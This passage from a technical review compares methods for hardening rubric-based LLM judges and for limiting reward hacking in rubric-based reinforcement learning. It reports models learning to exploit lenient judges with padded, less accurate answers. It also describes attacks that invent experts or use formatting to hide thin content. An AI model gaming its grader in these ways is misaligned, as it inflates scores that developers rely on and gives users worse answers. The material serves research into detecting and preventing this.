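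An operator who plans to rely on a panel of judges can test it by having each one score the same attack responses. PReMISE measures the VFR with DeepSeek-V3 alone, so its figures can't show how much a panel would help.

### One exchange rate for every criterion

The constrained rubric applies its rule to each criterion separately, so no criterion may lose agreement even if another gains some. This is wasteful if the operator mainly cares about the rubric as a whole. Suppose a rubric has two criteria, each with two possible rewrites:

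| Criterion | Rewrite | Change in α | Change in VFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for claims | A | 0 | −4 points |
| Evidence for claims | B | −0.02 | −20 points |
| Clear structure | A | 0 | −6 points |
| Clear structure | B | +0.02 | −5 points |

With δ = 0, rewrite A gives the lowest permitted VFR for both criteria. Average α stays the same and average VFR falls by 5 points. Suppose instead that the operator counts 0.01 of α as equal to 3 points of VFR across the whole rubric. For evidence, rewrite B is worth 20 − 6 = 14 points and A is worth 4. For structure, B is worth 5 + 6 = 11 points and A is worth 6. The operator therefore picks B for both criteria, which also leaves average α unchanged but lowers average VFR by 12.5 points.

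Using a single exchange rate between agreement and robustness works better because it lets the operator give up agreement where that adds a lot of robustness and regain it where that loses little. Whenever giving up the same amount of agreement adds more robustness on one criterion than on another, shifting some of the loss to the first criterion lowers the VFR without changing average α. Any exchange rate between 0.5 and 8 points leads to the same choices in this example, so the operator doesn't need to know the rate exactly.

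A limit on the rubric's average change in α is also easier to check than 20 separate limits. If each criterion's change has an independent error of 0.06, the average over 20 criteria has an error of about 0.013. The finished rubric still needs to be tested on new data.

Roy and colleagues could try this without writing new criteria, since their procedure already keeps the measured α and VFR of every accepted rewrite that no other beats on both. They would have to start from the rewrites accepted with δ = ∞, because δ = 0 excludes the rewrites that a single trade-off rate is meant to find, which worsen one measure for a worthwhile improvement in the other.

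Applying one trade-off rate to all criteria can sacrifice agreement on a criterion that matters by itself. If a hospital blocks any reply that scores low for safety, high agreement about structure does not make up for disagreement about safety. The operator can keep a separate limit on such a criterion and use the common rate for the rest. Changes in α and VFR should also count for more on criteria that have more weight in the total score.

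### Cases for each rubric

The constrained rubric is better when different people will apply it with different judge models and compare the results, as with a public benchmark. It also suits an operator who reports average quality for ordinary models, because attacks are rare and one exploit barely changes the average. For prompts like those in HH-RLHF, the unconstrained rubric is more robust but lowers agreement so much that few operators would want it.

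The unconstrained rubric makes more sense when people who stand to gain from a high score can read the criteria and submit many responses. If a single fixed judge does all the scoring, its disagreement with other models doesn't directly affect the results, although a low α may still indicate ambiguous wording. The judge's consistency across repeated runs matters more, and the unconstrained rubric also does worse there, with a higher flip rate. The operator can reduce this inconsistency by averaging several runs, which is simpler than finding judges with independent errors.

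When an operator has already chosen criteria for their fit to human preferences, δ = 0 isn't necessarily the cautious setting. In two of the four tests on such criteria, it produced a rubric with lower agreement and higher VFR than the other setting did, so it is worth refining under both and comparing the results on new data.

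## When a model is selected or trained on the rubric's scores

Roy and colleagues recommend the unconstrained rubric when its scores will be used for selection. This assumes that selecting or training on the scores will exploit the same loopholes their attacker found. They leave training to future work, so evidence about training has to come from other studies.

An attacker and a training run search in different ways. PReMISE's attacker reads the criterion and tries to cheat. A model in training usually never sees the rubric and has no instruction to cheat. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model writes several responses to each prompt, the judge scores them, and each response gets an advantage:

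advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. A loophole therefore matters only if some response in the group uses it, but even a small gain in score matters because the update repeats over thousands of prompts. The update has no equivalent of the VFR's threshold of 7, so an exploit that scores 5 becomes more likely if its group averages 4. A rubric rewrite that lowers every score by one point can lower the VFR, but it leaves every advantage unchanged.

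### Gains that stronger judges reject

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2026 by Anas Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, follows what a model learns from such scores. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. (The paper calls this judge a verifier.)

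The runs used different training judges. On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical verdicts and 76% of science verdicts. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel majority on 92% of both. The panel's verdicts were never used as rewards.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training reward kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues also calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

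| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Some of this would happen without exploitation. Once the model stops making real gains, the judge's random errors make up more of the new credits, even if the model has stopped changing. HealthBench scores are better evidence that the weak judge did harm. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the medical model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. In medical runs with larger models, of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected new credits also rose by about 25 percentage points under the weak judge.

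The training judge's mistakes were mostly ordinary. The three kinds already described, such as crediting a response that met only part of a criterion, each made up roughly a third of 53,447 false credits, and the proportions barely changed during training. PReMISE's attacker invents experts and uses formatting to hide thin content. These tricks can't be matched exactly to the judge's errors, but a judge using a criterion hardened against invented experts could still easily credit an answer that gives the shop's 30-day limit but omits another condition the criterion requires.

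### Rubrics that mostly reward adding content

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still reward a worse response if the rubric leaves something out. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare responses from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the original model on 500 prompts. The panel's three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

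The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to the rubrics' mix of criteria. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%. During training, the share of presence criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of error and prohibition criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%, and responses nearly tripled in length.

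Suppose the shop's rubric gives one point each for the time limit, the receipt, the refund method, the address and the opening hours, and one point for making no false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers three of the five details gets 4 points. A long answer that covers all five and invents an exception gets 5. Under this rubric, an answer can gain several points by adding material and lose at most one for false statements.

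The rise in errors may come mainly from longer responses. Among responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of incorrect claims (−0.01). These correlations can't prove that the presence criteria caused the decline.

The judges without the rubric still had instructions, which listed the five qualities in the table and emphasized factual errors, so the experiment compares a long, specific rubric with a short, general one. No people rated the responses. The result was much closer on HealthBench prompts, where the panel without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of untied prompts. The rubrics clearly left out qualities that the judges otherwise rewarded, but how much this matters depends on the prompts and on the alternative standard.

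### What rewriting a criterion could fix

Rewriting is best suited to criteria that a judge misapplies. If the judge credits content that a response only implies, the new wording can require an explicit statement. If it accepts a related topic instead of a specific claim, a false-positive anchor can describe that mistake. For criteria with several parts, another warning may not help. The grading prompt already instructed GPT-4o-mini to credit a criterion only if all its parts held, but the judge still gave credit when only some did. PReMISE's decomposition operator looks more promising because it can turn each part into a separate criterion.

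A better judge may help more than better rubric wording. With the same medical rubrics, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut the rate of rejected new credits at the end of training from 65% to at most 21%.

Omissions are harder to fix this way. Editing one criterion can compensate for a missing one only if the edit adds the missing requirement, for example by capping the completeness score of answers that make false claims. The VFR tests one criterion at a time, so it may not show that such an edit is needed. A bloated answer that meets every criterion may not count as an exploit of any of them. *RubricArmor* attacks the whole rubric, so it can find a missing requirement before training. Its rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 training comparisons.

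Lower agreement also matters more in training than the advice to use the unconstrained rubric suggests. If judges read a new clause differently, the model learns to satisfy the training judge's reading, and other judges may see no improvement. The unconstrained rubric could therefore close loopholes but also make the model fit one judge's reading more closely. Training the same model on each of PReMISE's three rubrics, then scoring the results with other judges, would show which effect is larger.

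### Varying which criteria count

A developer can also leave the wording alone and change which criteria contribute to the reward. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) leaves out a new random selection of about 30% or 50% of a prompt's criteria at each training step. All responses in a group are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then raises the reward only at steps that include that criterion.

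Suppose two responses each lead their group by 4 points, one from a single criterion worth 4 points and the other from four criteria worth 1 point each. If dropout keeps each criterion with an independent 50% chance, both leads average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. Dropout therefore makes the reward noisier for a response whose lead comes from one criterion than for one whose lead is spread over several. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

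They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored the models' responses to new prompts from two benchmarks. Without dropout, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The table gives Claude's average scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Training data | Model size | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
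|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical | 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical | 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science | 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science | 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science | 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

The science results are encouraging, but the medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. When Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with 50% dropout, the score was 23.1, so the 3-point gain disappeared. Most of the other figures come from a single run.

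A variant called Block Dropout removes similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate of a removed criterion can't keep rewarding the same trick. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest lead comes from the later of two pairs of 4B medical runs, but ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the earlier pair.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. With 50% dropout, the 8B science model still lost 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points above the late average with dropout. However, stopping there requires knowing when the peak has come, which the training judge's score doesn't show.

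Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't need a second judge. The model writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and they compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns to produce such responses without the rubric. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The signal costs less than a panel, and a developer could use it with or without dropout.

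Neither method adds a missing requirement to the rubric. The scores in *Rubric Dropout* also come from the benchmarks' own rubrics, so they can't show whether dropout prevents the loss of quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found when they removed the rubric.

### Revising the rubric while the model trains

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, October 2026) begins with the problem of judges giving credit for missing content. In one example, a criterion requires the model to ask where a patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

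To see how common this is, they took 1,000 responses that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied the criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of them and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements instead, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%. The required content therefore made some difference, but much less than it should have. Some of the original responses may have lacked the content, which would also be a failure of the judge.

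MetaRubric changes both the scoring and the rubric. The judge gives each criterion three scores: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to groups of criteria that the model often fails. It also uses the model's recent responses to find ambiguous wording and propose a clearer version. A revision must pass two tests:

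- Agreement with a reference panel on 20 held-out cases rises by more than 0.02.
- A reviewing model confirms that the original requirement hasn't changed.

The first test is weakened because the training judge and the reference panel are the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the panel is likely to share the judge's errors. If each case contributes one verdict, a single changed verdict also moves agreement by 0.05, which is enough to pass the test by chance.

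By the end of training on HealthBench, 45.2% of the 10,448 criteria had changed in wording or classification. The table shows a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy scores on HealthBench-Hard.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| GRPO with an unchanging judge | 10.56 |
| Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO | 13.28 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 |
| MetaRubric, with wording and weights frozen | 9.85 |
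| New run with MetaRubric's final rubric | 9.04 |

Fan and Yoon conclude from the last row that the sequence of revisions matters, because the final rubric addresses errors that the model makes late in training. If so, perfecting a rubric before training has limits. But the final rubric did worse than ordinary GRPO, so the revisions may instead have produced a rubric that doesn't work well for training. *RubricArmor*'s results suggest that rewriting a rubric before training can work when the rewrites come from deliberate attacks rather than from one model's training history.

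The evidence for revising rubrics during training is promising but limited. Each configuration was run only once, and changing the training algorithm alone did slightly better than MetaRubric on this test. With the 8-billion-parameter model, though, MetaRubric scored higher than Dr. GRPO, 10.34 to 9.72.

### Agreement and comparable scores

The three approaches have different effects on whether a developer can compare scores from different points in training.

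| Approach | Wording during training | Comparing scores over time | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite once beforehand | Fixed | Straightforward after the rewrite | PReMISE measured α, but only on ordinary responses |
| Revise during training | Changes between stages | Requires rescoring under one version | MetaRubric reports no α between different judges |
| Vary the criteria | Fixed | Straightforward with the full rubric | *Rubric Dropout* compares two judges but reports no α |

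When a rubric's wording or weights change during training, a rising reward could mean that the responses have improved or that the new rubric is easier to satisfy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* warns that updating the rubric and the model together can create feedback loops and let the criteria drift. Fan and Yoon keep their benchmarks fixed, so their final results are comparable, but they don't report how much a revision changes the score of the same response. A developer could measure this by saving responses from each stage and scoring them all under both the first and the latest rubric.

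Dropout avoids the problem because the judge still marks every criterion. The training reward uses only a subset, but the developer can record the full score without any extra judging. Dropout also doesn't change the rubric's wording, so it can't alter α on a fixed set of responses. It can affect agreement on the responses the model later writes, and this effect can be estimated from the published pass rates. The table shows the 8B models at step 600, with α calculated from the two judges' verdicts on individual criteria.

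| Run | GPT-4o-mini passes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 passes | Judges disagree | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 87.7% | 48.7% | 44.0% | −0.01 |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 87.1% | 52.3% | 41.0% | 0.03 |
| Science, no dropout | 89.5% | 46.0% | 43.5% | 0.00 |
| Science, 50% dropout | 88.3% | 53.4% | 34.8% | 0.16 |

Without dropout, the two judges agree about as often as chance would predict, mostly because GPT-4o-mini is far more lenient, which α counts as disagreement. These values aren't comparable with PReMISE's, which come from other judges comparing pairs of responses. Without matching figures from before training, the table also can't show how much of the disagreement training caused. But on the medical benchmark, the gap between the two judges' average scores widened from 29 to as much as 44 points during the run without dropout.
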